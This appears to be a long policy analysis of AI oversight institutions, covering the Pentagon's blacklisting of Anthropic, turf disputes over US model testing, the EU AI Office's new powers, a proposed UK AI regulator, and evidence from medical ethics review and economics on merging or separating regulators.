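Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Defense Department, but it did not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", Hindustan Times reported. That overstates Anthropic's power, since its conditions applied only to its own models and the department could buy others. The department soon reached a deal with OpenAI, which says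 it has the same red lines. This is hard to reconcile with the department's demand, unless the two contracts express the limits differently.

On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government had never given to an American company. The department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them on department work. Anthropic (2026) complained in its appeal brief that one determination, also dated 3 March, didn't reach the company until 19 March.

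Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which ruled differently. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports the first ruling, by Judge Rita Lin in California. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains the second, by a divided appeals court in Washington.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
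|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the department retaliate for protected speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Most of the difference comes from the statutes' wording. The second statute covers anybody who may "manipulate" how a product works, and the majority held that Anthropic did so by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, however good its intentions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the word appears beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" and should carry a similar meaning, because otherwise the government could blacklist any contractor that enforces lawful conditions it dislikes.

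The courts disagreed about the facts on retaliation, though both relied on the department's continued interest in doing business with Anthropic. Lin noted that the department kept pursuing work with the company after the designation, which she thought inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. The appeals court noted that the department had kept up the relationship after Anthropic published articles calling for limits on AI, and took this as evidence that the articles weren't the problem. These observations are compatible, since a department that keeps trying to buy a product probably doesn't believe the seller is a saboteur and may not care much about the seller's articles either. It wants the product on better terms, and a blacklist puts strong pressure on the seller to agree to them.

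Because the department had used two statutes, it needed only one designation to survive in court. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) makes this point. If each designation had an even chance of surviving, and the cases were independent, there would be a 75% chance that at least one survived. The first designation is subject to a permanent injunction, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, but contractors must still follow the restrictions under the second. Anthropic had challenged the appeals court's ruling by mid-November, and the ban remained in force in the meantime.

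A developer could meet both departments' demands by selling the military a less restricted version than it gives the public. Anthropic already had a separate version of Claude for government use. But National Law Review warns that the appeals court's reading could apply to any supplier able to update its software or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. A filter added at Commerce's request changes what the product will refuse to do, and if that filter ended up in a military version, the Defense Department could treat the change as a supply-chain risk. It might never do so, but the ruling doesn't require it to consider why the developer made the change.

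Other parts of the government cooperated with Anthropic during the lawsuits. The company reports that it spent ten weeks that spring helping officials from the Treasury, Commerce, the White House and the security agencies develop the approach behind Executive Order 14409. In early June, around the time Trump signed the order, the Defense Department reaffirmed its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, according to MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*.

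### Who tests the models

Before June 2026, the Commerce Department's testing centre was the obvious place for a developer to take a new model. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's main point of contact for testing, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. CAISI was to lead unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers under voluntary agreements with developers.

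The White House intervened at the centre even before the executive order. In April, it removed the new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In May, it told the centre to take down an announcement of testing agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI. In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

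Some officials saw this as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to take over model testing, and complained that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's role. Sacks worried instead that overzealous testing would slow releases, whoever was in charge. A White House spokeswoman denied any conflict and said the entire administration was working closely together.

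Two testers could be better than one because they have different strengths. The NSA knows how foreign hackers work and can use classified information in its tests. CAISI has well-regarded technical staff, can test for biological and chemical dangers that the order leaves out, and used to publish its results. Its reports gave other approval bodies, such as a company's board or a foreign regulator, evidence that didn't come from the developer. Officials may have had a sound reason to stop reports that could help attackers, but the halt also applied to CAISI's other assessments, and the NSA's classified results can't replace those.

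CAISI seems to have had little influence on that summer's most important decisions. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes it as only peripherally involved in those about Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, though it apparently tested the Anthropic model days before the shutdown and its head was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities. The article also notes that the developers' safety documents for these models list flaws found by Britain's AISI but none found by CAISI. This comparison may be unfair, since CAISI could have reported flaws privately. CAISI is also much smaller, with a budget of $10 million a year, between a sixth and an eighth of AISI's.

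Agencies were due to finish the framework for testing covered models at the start of August. De Mooy reported on 5 August that the White House intended to keep it secret. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know, including which models it covers and whether developers may still share models with foreign governments. If developers may not, AISI, which has been finding flaws that others missed, could lose access to their models.

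The government has good reason to keep its tests secret, because a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn what the government looks for. That reasoning doesn't extend to the whole framework. De Mooy notes that export rules have for decades included simple public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. A similar public threshold for AI would let developers know in advance whether to expect a review.

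In the autumn the centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report on 12 October that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said coordination problems with Commerce had made the move necessary.

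In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that officials at the centre had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. AP relied on two former officials who didn't want to be named, and the White House didn't respond to specific questions. Critics feared that political staff would alter or suppress unwelcome findings, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Either is possible, but the informality is itself a problem because the centre still formally belongs to Commerce and has no permanent director. Its staff now have two sets of superiors, neither of whom clearly outranks the other. This makes the centre, which was supposed to supply evidence to everyone else, a small case of common agency.

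### Coordination, rivalry and what remains secret

The agencies did coordinate in some cases. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA were told to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws jointly with the industry, and it started work in July. Lutnick's invitation to Cairncross and Kratsios was an attempt to share control of testing before anyone tried to take it. He also described the aim of the Fable 5 review as "alignment across the US Government", which suggests the agencies weren't aligned when the review began.

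Anthropic says the US government took part in testing Fable 5's safeguards for weeks before the launch. The testers evidently could not commit the rest of the government to the result, so the company could pass one federal review and then face an export order three days after release. A rule requiring agencies to settle their objections before a launch, or show that something has changed since, would have exposed the disagreement earlier.

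The evidence of rivalry is weaker, because most of it comes from unnamed officials who had something to gain. Transformer attributes the Fable 5 decision to a "war of influence" in which Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the White House chief of staff and several business leaders had more say than Lutnick, whose department formally made the decision. The removal of Burns and the halt to CAISI's reports are documented and fit this account, but they also fit a simpler one, in which officials distrusted Anthropic and worried about publishing details of hacking tools.

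The public doesn't know what officials had learned about the Fable 5 bypass beyond Amazon's report, how they chose the organisations that could use Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, whether the NSA has declared any model covered, or who made the decision on 12 June. A duty to consult the agencies that wanted defenders to have Mythos 5 might have prevented the general shutdown if Commerce acted without hearing from them, but it would have changed nothing if the White House had heard them all and went ahead anyway.

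## Giving one body the lead

Naming a lead body is one way to prevent cases like Fable 5, where one part of the US government helped test a model and another then restricted it. A lead body has final or sole authority over a decision that several bodies have an interest in. The others can still supply facts and object, but they no longer have separate powers over the decision.

### Which powers move and which stay

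A lead body needs a clearly defined decision to make, such as whether the public may use a model and on what conditions. It also needs control over the means to carry it out. If a company gave its safety team the final say over release but let the deployment team keep changing the access list, the two teams would go on working against each other.

The other bodies should keep their access to information, because the lead body will otherwise learn only what the developer tells it. They should also have a right to give advice by a deadline and get a written answer. A lead body that has to explain in writing why it rejected a warning can't easily claim later that it never saw it.

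Some bodies may also need a narrow veto, tied to a limit that everyone can check. In the earlier two-team example, availability above 5 would have let somebody build a biological weapon. A biosecurity group could have the power to stop any release above 5 but no say below it. A veto over anything the group considers "unacceptable" would be much broader and in effect restore the old arrangement.

A developer that is refused permission will nearly always look for a way to challenge the refusal, and most legal systems provide one. A body that thinks the lead body has been too lenient also needs a way to appeal, or every appeal will push towards release. The rules must also settle whether the model stays available during an appeal, because a developer gains from delay if it does and an objector gains if it doesn't.

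Giving one body the lead can work better than a contest even if that body isn't neutral. In the two-team example, both teams do better when either one sets both controls to suit itself than when they compete. That result depends on the numbers chosen, and letting one team decide doesn't protect a strict limit, so the narrow veto is worth keeping.

The price is that no second approval stands behind the lead body to catch its mistakes.

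### What the European Union centralised in 2026

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for AI in all EU countries and divides their enforcement among several bodies. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), oversees general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities check most products built with AI. Notified bodies, mostly private firms with government authorisation, assess some products before sale.

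The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved part of this work to the EU's AI Office. It was published in the EU's official journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The office's new powers applied from 2 August, as Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* reports.

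The AI Office now has sole authority to enforce the Act for two groups of AI systems. One is systems built on a general-purpose model by the company that made the model, or by another company in the same corporate group. The other is systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The first group has exceptions, where national authorities keep control:

- medical devices and other products that already have their own EU safety laws
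- critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply
- systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions, in certain cases
- systems used in the administration of justice

The division can put two nearly identical products under different authorities. If a model developer sells a tool that ranks job applicants, the AI Office supervises it, but if an independent company builds the same tool on the same model, a national authority does. A decent reason for this is that the AI Office already oversees the developer's model and can examine the model and the tool together. But a developer that prefers a national authority could license its model to an outside firm and let that firm sell the tool.

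For systems under the AI Office, the amendments follow the design described above fairly closely. Companies report serious incidents to the AI Office, which must pass the information to the authority in the provider's country. Before the AI Office restricts or withdraws a system in a country, it must notify that country's authority, but it doesn't need the authority's consent.

A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, either announcing that it will use its powers or explaining why it won't. The system normally stays on sale while the AI Office decides, so a chatbot that is harming people could keep doing so for months. The national authority can't use the AI Act to restrict the system in the meantime, though it may have powers under other laws.

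Appeal rights are also uneven. A company can challenge the AI Office's decisions at the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. When the AI Office turns down a national authority's request, it gives the authority its reasons, but the EU's amendments set out no similar procedure for challenging the refusal.

The AI Office has strong powers of its own. It can inspect a company's premises, make a company's promises legally binding, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. But it can't manage alone, because when a system it oversees needs an outside assessment before sale, the Commission must assign the assessment to notified bodies. The Commission can immediately withdraw the work from a notified body that performs badly. The company pays the notified body directly.

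### One medical tool and the bodies that oversee it

A medical product shows how much of the old division remains. Suppose a firm in Spain uses an American developer's general-purpose model to build a tool that reads chest scans and drafts diagnoses. The tool is risky enough that EU law on medical devices requires a notified body to assess it. This requirement also makes the tool "high-risk" under the AI Act, whose main duties for such products will apply from 2 August 2028.

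| Body | What it oversees | Its lever |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | The general-purpose model underneath | Orders and fines for the model's developer |
| Notified body | The tool before sale | Refusing a certificate, which keeps the tool off the market |
| National medical device authority | The tool once it is on sale | Restricting or withdrawing it |
| Data protection authority | Patients' personal data | Stopping unlawful use of the data |
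| Equality body | Discrimination between groups of patients | Obtaining documents, plus any powers under its own law |

The Spanish firm first approaches the American developer, because it can't show that the tool is safe without knowing something about the model. The two companies must agree in writing what information, technical access and help the developer will provide. Since the amendments, breaching that duty can lead to a fine.

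The firm then takes the tool to a notified body for a single assessment of medical safety and AI, because the European Union made the AI requirements part of the medical assessment. The notified body must be competent in both subjects. Bodies that already assess medical devices can assess the AI requirements for now, but they have until January 2028 to apply for authorisation under the AI Act. Where medical device law allows it, they can file one application for both authorisations.

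Once the tool is on sale, the national medical device authority takes over. As the sector regulator, it normally also acts as the tool's market surveillance authority under the AI Act, so one agency enforces both the medical device rules and the AI Act. This would hold even if the American developer had itself built the tool, because medical devices are an exception to the AI Office's sole authority. An equality body that suspects the tool works worse for some ethnic groups can get the documents through the medical authority, which must ask the firm for them if necessary.

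Oversight is weakest when a fault in the tool comes from the underlying model. Suppose the American developer retrains its model and the tool starts to miss a type of tumour. The medical authority can take the tool off the market, but it has no power over how the developer trains the model. The AI Office supervises the developer, but the developer may not have broken any rule for general-purpose models if its model has only got slightly worse at reading scans. If the medical authority can't get the information it needs about the model, an older provision of the Act lets it ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever the Office considers relevant. The tool maker's contract with the developer may well be the quickest remedy.

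The exception for medical products appears in the rule on companies that build on their own models, but not in the rule on search engines and platforms. Under a literal reading, if somebody put such a tool inside a very large search engine, the AI Office would enforce the AI Act for the tool while the medical authority enforced medical device law.

The amendments also moved some work away from the AI Act. Machinery will get its AI requirements through the EU's machinery law. For other products, including medical devices, the Commission has until August 2027 to specify where an existing product law protects people at least as well as the AI Act does, so that the matching AI Act requirement can be limited. The EU has therefore named different leads for different kinds of product, which is easier for companies that make one kind than for a model developer whose customers make all of them.

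### The proposal for a single British regulator

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Office with powers over companies. At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both houses of Parliament, complains in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that none of them coordinates the rest, so people harmed by AI may find that nobody can help them.

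In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single independent oversight body. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the body would have the power to test AI systems, approve high-risk uses in advance, ban or withdraw systems with unacceptable risks, publish binding codes of practice, and order remedies for individuals at little cost to them. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, wanted a regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement", as quoted in UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

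The AI Security Institute would stay separate. Developers of powerful models would have to submit them to the institute for testing, which they now do voluntarily, but the new body would have the power to prohibit a release. This split is sensible if the new body receives the institute's results in time and in full.

The effect of adding a lead body depends on which powers the existing regulators would give up. If all 13 keep their present powers, developers would have a fourteenth body to satisfy. If they lose their powers over AI, the new body would have to understand banking, medicine, policing and employment. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, warn that a central regulator could lack specialist knowledge of how different industries use AI. This objection is weaker if the specialist regulators keep a right to advise and the lead body only settles disputes and fills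 gaps.

The regulators weren't pushing for a merger. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy weren't "insurmountable under the current legislation". It has an interest in keeping its role, but it also knows its own caseload better than anyone. Computer Weekly reported that others who gave evidence to the committee stressed closer cooperation and more money.

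The government hasn't taken up the idea. Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that the government's response, due in mid-November, made no commitment to an AI bill, an oversight body with legal powers or a legal basis for the AI Security Institute.

### What single ethics review did to time and cost

Nobody has measured how a lead body affects the speed or quality of AI approvals, but American medical research has tried something similar. Before a study can involve patients, an ethics committee called an institutional review board has to approve it. A study at 40 hospitals used to need approval from each hospital's board.

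For *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006), Lee Green and three colleagues sent one low-risk observational study to 43 clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs and recorded what its review involved. They had designed the study to qualify for expedited review, a shorter procedure than a meeting of the full board.

| Decision on the same study | Number of sites |
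|---|---|
| Exempt from review, although it didn't qualify | 1 |
| Expedited review | 10 |
| Full review | 31 |
| Rejected as too risky | 1 |

The approvals used about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months, or roughly 109 hours per site. Approval took from 52 to 798 days. About three-quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, mostly for changes to the wording of the consent form. Only 12% of sites wanted any change to the substance or procedures. Two sites insisted on provisions that increased the risk to participants, so the extra reviews didn't reliably make the study safer.

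In medical research, the other sites could go ahead despite the single rejection. If those sites had been approval bodies for one AI model, each with a veto, that rejection would have stopped the release everywhere.

Separate boards don't always differ so much. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* followed a study of how to improve hospital care at 14 sites and found many similarities between their boards. The sites took an average of 45 days to submit the application after receiving the materials, the boards took 14 days to approve it, and the sites took another 30 days to begin. Because the boards accounted for only about a sixth of the total, a faster board would have saved little time, though a single application might have shortened the first stage. The study's design and the sites' prepared materials probably helped, which suggests that a standard application can achieve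 some of what a merger does.

The United States chose to merge the reviews. The National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research, required a single board for most multi-site studies from 25 January 2018, and a wider federal rule followed on 20 January 2020 (*Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model*). *The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)* summarises the case for the change, which was that separate reviews were slow and expensive, contradicted one another and may have made studies less likely to meet ethical standards. Other countries have the problem too. *IRB challenges in multisite studies* (McCausland, Haigh and colleagues, 2024) describes the burden of applying to several local boards for an Irish study of ageing.

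The best cost figures predate the federal rule. The National Cancer Institute set up a central board for its large cancer trials in 2001, and Todd Wagner and colleagues evaluated it in *Costs and Benefits of the National Cancer Institute Central Institutional Review Board* (2010). They surveyed staff at hospitals that used the central board and at hospitals that relied on their own. Reviews were about 34 days faster with the central board, and each new trial took research staff 6 fewer hours. The saving was $717 per initial review. But the central board cost $161,000 a month to run, about $55,000 more than it saved.

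If only initial reviews are counted, the board would have needed to do about 225 a month to pay for itself. Hospitals didn't always use it as intended, and some repeated work it had already done. Hospitals chose whether to join, and those with more efficient research offices may have been keener to do so, which could have skewed the comparison. Fewer than half of the ethics board staff answered the survey. Wagner and colleagues didn't try to measure whether the central reviews were better or worse, because there was no accepted definition of a good review.

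Evidence on the national requirement itself is thinner. *Pediatric specific challenges of the single institutional review board mandate* reports that data on the benefits are scarce and opinion is divided. There seems to be no good national comparison of time or cost before and after 2018. Researchers do report new administrative work. Hospitals have to sign agreements to rely on one another's boards, and by March 2023 more than 1,080 institutions had joined a common agreement, according to *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research*. Caldwell, Trullinger and Denne (2020), in *4186 Single IRB and the CTSI*, describe a post that Indiana created in 2018 mainly to handle communication between the single board and the sites. Some effort evidently shifted from duplicate reviews to coordination.

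Merging review bodies should also lose less in medical research than in AI, because ethics boards at different hospitals had the same job and read the same protocol. A safety group, a trade ministry and a privacy regulator look for different things, so removing two of them would remove checks that the third doesn't make.

### When opposed investigators find more

Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole give a reason not to merge the bodies in their 1999 paper *Advocates*. They ask how to get people to look for evidence on both sides of a question when the people in charge can reward them only for the decision that results. They conclude that it is often better to appoint an advocate for each side, as courts do.

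For example, suppose a model is available only to vetted firms. Evidence that it is dangerous would lead to withdrawal, and evidence that it is safe and useful would lead to general release. If investigators find both kinds of evidence or neither, access stays as it is. Each search costs 1 and has a 40% chance of finding evidence.

Suppose one investigator gets a reward of 10 if the evidence changes the decision. An investigator who plans to search one side has a 40% chance of the reward. Planning to search both sides raises the chance to only 48%, since the reward then comes only when exactly one search succeeds. The second search adds 0.8 to the expected reward but costs 1, so the investigator skips it. If each search had a 50% chance of success, the second would add nothing, and no reward for changing the decision, however large, would make it worthwhile.

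Now suppose there are two advocates, and each gets 10 only if the decision goes its way. Each has a 24% chance of winning, which happens when it finds something and its opponent doesn't. That chance is worth 2.4, so both search. A reward as low as 4.2 would be enough to make them both search, at an expected total cost of 2. Persuading the single investigator to make both searches would take a reward of 12.5, at an expected cost of 6.

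An investigator that can search for evidence on one side at a time has an even simpler incentive, which is to stop as soon as it finds something. Anything else it finds could only undo the change it is rewarded for. The reward needn't be money. An official who has built a career on catching dangerous products may have little urge to look for evidence that a product is harmless.

The argument fails if a superior can reward the evidence itself, for instance by checking that the investigator ran every required test on both sides, because one body can then do both jobs. Advocates also have a reason to hide evidence that hurts their own case, so the method works best when the opponent has a fair chance of finding what they hide. That chance is doubtful where the developer controls access to the model and one of the advocates works for the developer.

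Advocates need access to the evidence and a hearing, but they don't need vetoes. Dewatripont and Tirole's result therefore supports having separate investigators, and it is compatible with a lead body that acts as the judge. A company could ask one team to argue for release and another to argue against it, show both the same test results, and have a third party decide.

### When separate regulators are harder to capture

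Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort raise the problem of capture, which a judge doesn't solve because the judge may be the one captured. Their 1999 paper, *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, models regulators who might hide what they know about a firm in return for favours. A regulator that sees everything about the firm has a lot of discretion, so it can do a lot for the firm. If the government splits the information between two regulators, each can do less for the firm. The government can then spend less to keep them honest, and the public is better off.

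As a rough illustration, suppose that hiding a flaw in a model is worth 10 to its developer, and that an official would keep quiet in return for a favour worth 6, such as a well-paid job later. With one regulator, the developer provides the favour and makes a net gain of 4. With two regulators who both know about the flaw, it would have to provide favours worth 12, so it doesn't try. This protection disappears if only one of them has seen the evidence, because the developer then needs to silence only that one.

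Separating regulators does little good if they are honest anyway, and it still brings the delays and weaker incentives described earlier. It also fails if one person can pressure all of them. In the United States in 2026, the testing centre and the National Cyber Director were formally separate, but the White House could tell the centre to stop publishing. Two agencies under one president may be little better protected from political capture than a single agency, though they could still be harder for a company to win over.

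The two papers therefore favour separation under different conditions. Opposed investigators are most useful when the evidence is hard to find and points both ways. Separate regulators are most useful when the developer is rich, the officials can expect to work for it later, and each regulator can publish its findings without the other's permission. If the bodies have the same aim, read the same file and face little pressure, as the hospital ethics boards mostly did, merging them is easier to defend.

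The EU's medical tool falls between these cases. Its maker chooses and pays the notified body, which gives that body a commercial reason to be lenient. The medical device authority doesn't depend on the maker's fees in the same way, and it can withdraw the tool later. This protects against a lenient assessor, but only after patients have started to rely on the tool, and only if the authority has enough staff to check it.

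## Keeping the bodies separate under common rules

Separate bodies can agree on how to use their levers, but a promise isn't enough if each body gains by breaking it. Suppose the deployment and safety teams from the earlier example end their contest and agree on the better settings of *x* = 5.6 for access and *y* = 0 for refusals. Whether the agreement lasts depends on how much each team could gain by breaking it while the other keeps to it.

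As shown earlier, the deployment team would be tempted to widen access to 6.67 and the safety team to raise *y* to 1.07. Either team would gain 1.71 by cheating, but the safety team would lose 4.55 if the deployment team cheated, and the deployment team would lose 10.52 if the safety team did. A penalty of more than 1.71 would prevent this if every breach were detected. If only half were detected, the penalty would have to exceed 3.41.

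When two teams deal with each other repeatedly, the risk of losing future cooperation can sometimes replace a penalty. If the losses are weekly and a breach sends both teams back to their old contest, the safety team loses 5.12 and the deployment team loses 23.04 in one week, so neither should cheat to gain 1.71. But this deterrent can be weak. If a breach goes unnoticed for four weeks, the safety team gains 6.83, which is more than it would lose in a week of the contest. The deployment team would also lose 23.04 a week by punishing the safety team, so the safety team may expect to be forgiven. And a manager who is about to leave has little future cooperation to lose.

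### Who can make a rule binding

A company's chief executive can impose a rule on both teams and enforce it. A president can do the same for some government agencies but seldom has the time, and agencies in different countries have no common superior.

In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), the legal scholars Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi explain why US lawmakers so often give several agencies overlapping powers, and argue that merging the agencies won't solve the problems this causes. The average US law gives powers to almost three executive agencies, according to a figure cited in *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*.

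Freeman and Rossi describe three kinds of coordination tool: requirements that agencies interact, formal agreements between them, and joint policymaking. These differ in how firmly they bind. An agency can satisfy a duty to consult by hearing the other agency's views and then doing what it had planned. A signed agreement can settle who tests what and who sends which documents to whom, but courts rarely enforce such agreements and either side can usually withdraw. A joint rule also binds outsiders, and an agency has to go through a formal procedure to change its part.

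In 2010, for example, the US Environmental Protection Agency and the national highway safety agency issued a joint rule for new cars. The first limited greenhouse gases and the second set fuel economy standards. They acted under separate laws and didn't need to share a goal, but they designed the standards so that a manufacturer could meet both with the same fleet.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises agencies on their procedures, based a recommendation on Freeman and Rossi's work. The recommendation covers joint rules, agreements and consultation. Freeman and Rossi disclose that Freeman, as a White House counselor in 2009 and 2010, had worked on several of the policies they describe.

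*When we walk in the White House* also reports that agencies start most joint policymaking voluntarily, without an order from Congress or the president. That is encouraging, but it probably applies mostly to matters where nobody gains by cheating, such as a common form for test results. Once two agencies use the same form, neither has much reason to switch. But an agency can gain by breaking a promise not to use a lever, as the two teams show, so that kind of promise is more likely to need the backing of a law or a superior.

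Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, warns that coordination by law may blur the lines of accountability within the executive and make agencies harder for a president to control. For AI, a joint licence could leave the public unsure which agency to blame for a dangerous model. The agencies could avoid some of this confusion by each signing its own part of the decision.

### A fixed order of review

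A fixed order of review stops each body from waiting to see what the others do, and can save work. Suppose a privacy check takes 2 days and blocks 20% of releases, while a weapons test takes 20 days and blocks 5%. With the privacy check first, reviewers spend an average of 18 days on each release (2 + 0.8 × 20). In the opposite order, they spend 21.9 days (20 + 0.95 × 2).

Against that, a queue adds up the waiting times and may make the last reviewers relax.

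Since 2011, a drug company in Australia has been able to apply at the same time to the regulator that licenses medicines and to the committee that recommends which ones the public scheme should subsidise. *Improving Interactions Between Health Technology Assessment Bodies and Regulatory Agencies* explains that the two bodies work in parallel, but the drug can't get a subsidy until it has a licence. If the regulator grants the licence first, the committee's staff check that the proposed subsidy matches it exactly, and the committee reconsiders if it doesn't. By 2012, the committee had put off decisions on five products until the regulator had reached its view.

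The same review found that drugs that took the licensing regulator longer than average to assess typically got a negative recommendation on subsidy. The delay may not be the cause, since a weak application would do badly with both bodies. An AI developer's hosting partner could similarly start its review during the safety tests, but sign last and only for the version that passed.

### One file for several decisions

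A shared evidence file records which version of the model is under review, who will use it, and every test result, including the bad ones. It would have helped the FAA staff who were judging different versions of MCAS. It also records any refusal to approve the model, in case the developer resubmits the same one.

Any error in the file would affect all the bodies, so each should add at least one test of its own, chosen without asking the developer.

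Approval bodies can share evidence and still decide separately, as two American health agencies do. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medical device. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) decide whether Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, will pay for it. Since 2011, the two agencies have offered manufacturers Parallel Review, in which both comment on the design of the main clinical trial before it starts, then examine the results at the same time. Each applies its own legal standard. The FDA asks whether the device is safe and effective, while CMS asks whether it is "reasonable and necessary" for Medicare patients.

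The agencies finished quickly when the process worked. A national decision on Medicare coverage typically takes six to nine months, according to FDA's *Medical Device Coverage Initiatives*. Cologuard, a home test for bowel cancer, got its coverage decision less than two months after its approval in 2014. FoundationOne CDx, a genetic test for tumours, got its decision about three and a half months after its approval in 2017.

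Only those two devices had completed Parallel Review by December 2024, out of 97 formal requests. Sexton, Perl and colleagues (2023), in *Time From Authorization by the US Food and Drug Administration*, followed 64 novel devices and tests authorised between 2016 and 2019. It took 5.7 years for half of them to get even nominal Medicare coverage, so manufacturers had good reason to want a faster route. Yet only two of the 64 went through Parallel Review or a related programme.

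The problem with a joint file seems to be that it has to satisfy the more demanding agency. CMS wants evidence about older patients, who often have several illnesses, and about how people feel and function. A manufacturer might therefore need a bigger and longer trial, which would delay sales to everyone, including patients whose insurers would have paid without the extra evidence. The trial could also meet the FDA's targets but miss Medicare's, leaving an awkward result on record.

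Manufacturers were much more interested in advice. By December 2024 the FDA had matched 158 requests with insurers willing to comment on a planned trial, and some of those meetings led companies to add sites, measure other outcomes or change which patients they enrolled. Citeline's *Despite Only Two Parallel Review Success Stories, CMS Touts Better Coordination* quotes a CMS official who argued that the number of completed reviews shouldn't be the only measure of success. She has a point, although claims of better communication are hard to check.

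Evidence also explains only part of the delay. Sexton and colleagues found no significant difference in time to coverage between products with and without top-quality trials. The manufacturer's size mattered far more, with 68% of large companies' products covered within five years, compared with 19% of small companies'. A shared file can't do much to help a company that lacks the staff to deal with two agencies.

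In August 2026, the agencies proposed a new route that involves Medicare before the trial begins. Under CMS's *Regulatory Alignment for Predictable and Immediate Device Coverage Pathway* (2026), the agencies would agree on the outcomes to measure. CMS would then publish a proposed coverage decision on the day of the FDA's authorisation and aim to finalise it 60 or 90 days later, depending on the type of device. Few devices may qualify. Newberger and Lenz (2026), in *RAPID Device Coverage*, calculate that more than 40% of the "breakthrough" devices already authorised reached the market by a route that the proposal mostly excludes.

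For AI, this suggests that the bodies should agree on the tests before anyone runs them, when an extra test is easiest to add. It also suggests that each body should decide when it has what it needs. If a defence ministry wants six months of trials before it buys a model, the other bodies shouldn't have to wait just because they share a file with it.

### Whether one audit could serve several states

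On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, to pass a safety law for frontier developers. The three laws seem well suited to a shared audit. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that their definitions, requirements and means of enforcement are nearly identical, and that OpenAI has endorsed them as a de facto national standard. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, all three states require large developers to adopt a safety framework, publish transparency reports, report serious incidents and file disclosure statements.

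According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois will require large developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year from 1 January 2027, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have no such requirement. California therefore has no audit of its own that the Illinois one could replace, but its officials could use an Illinois report as evidence and decide how much weight to give it.

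Even so, one auditor could probably do most of the work for several authorities. It could establish once whether a developer ran the tests it promised, kept its records and reported an incident on time, since those facts are the same in Illinois and California. It could then write a separate opinion under each state's law. The White House accord also calls for an external auditor, and a developer would hope to use the same firm for both.

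Lawyers differ on how far the states have converged. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common model, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), describes a patchwork. Both descriptions fit, because the states' rules are converging but still differ in places, including on audits.

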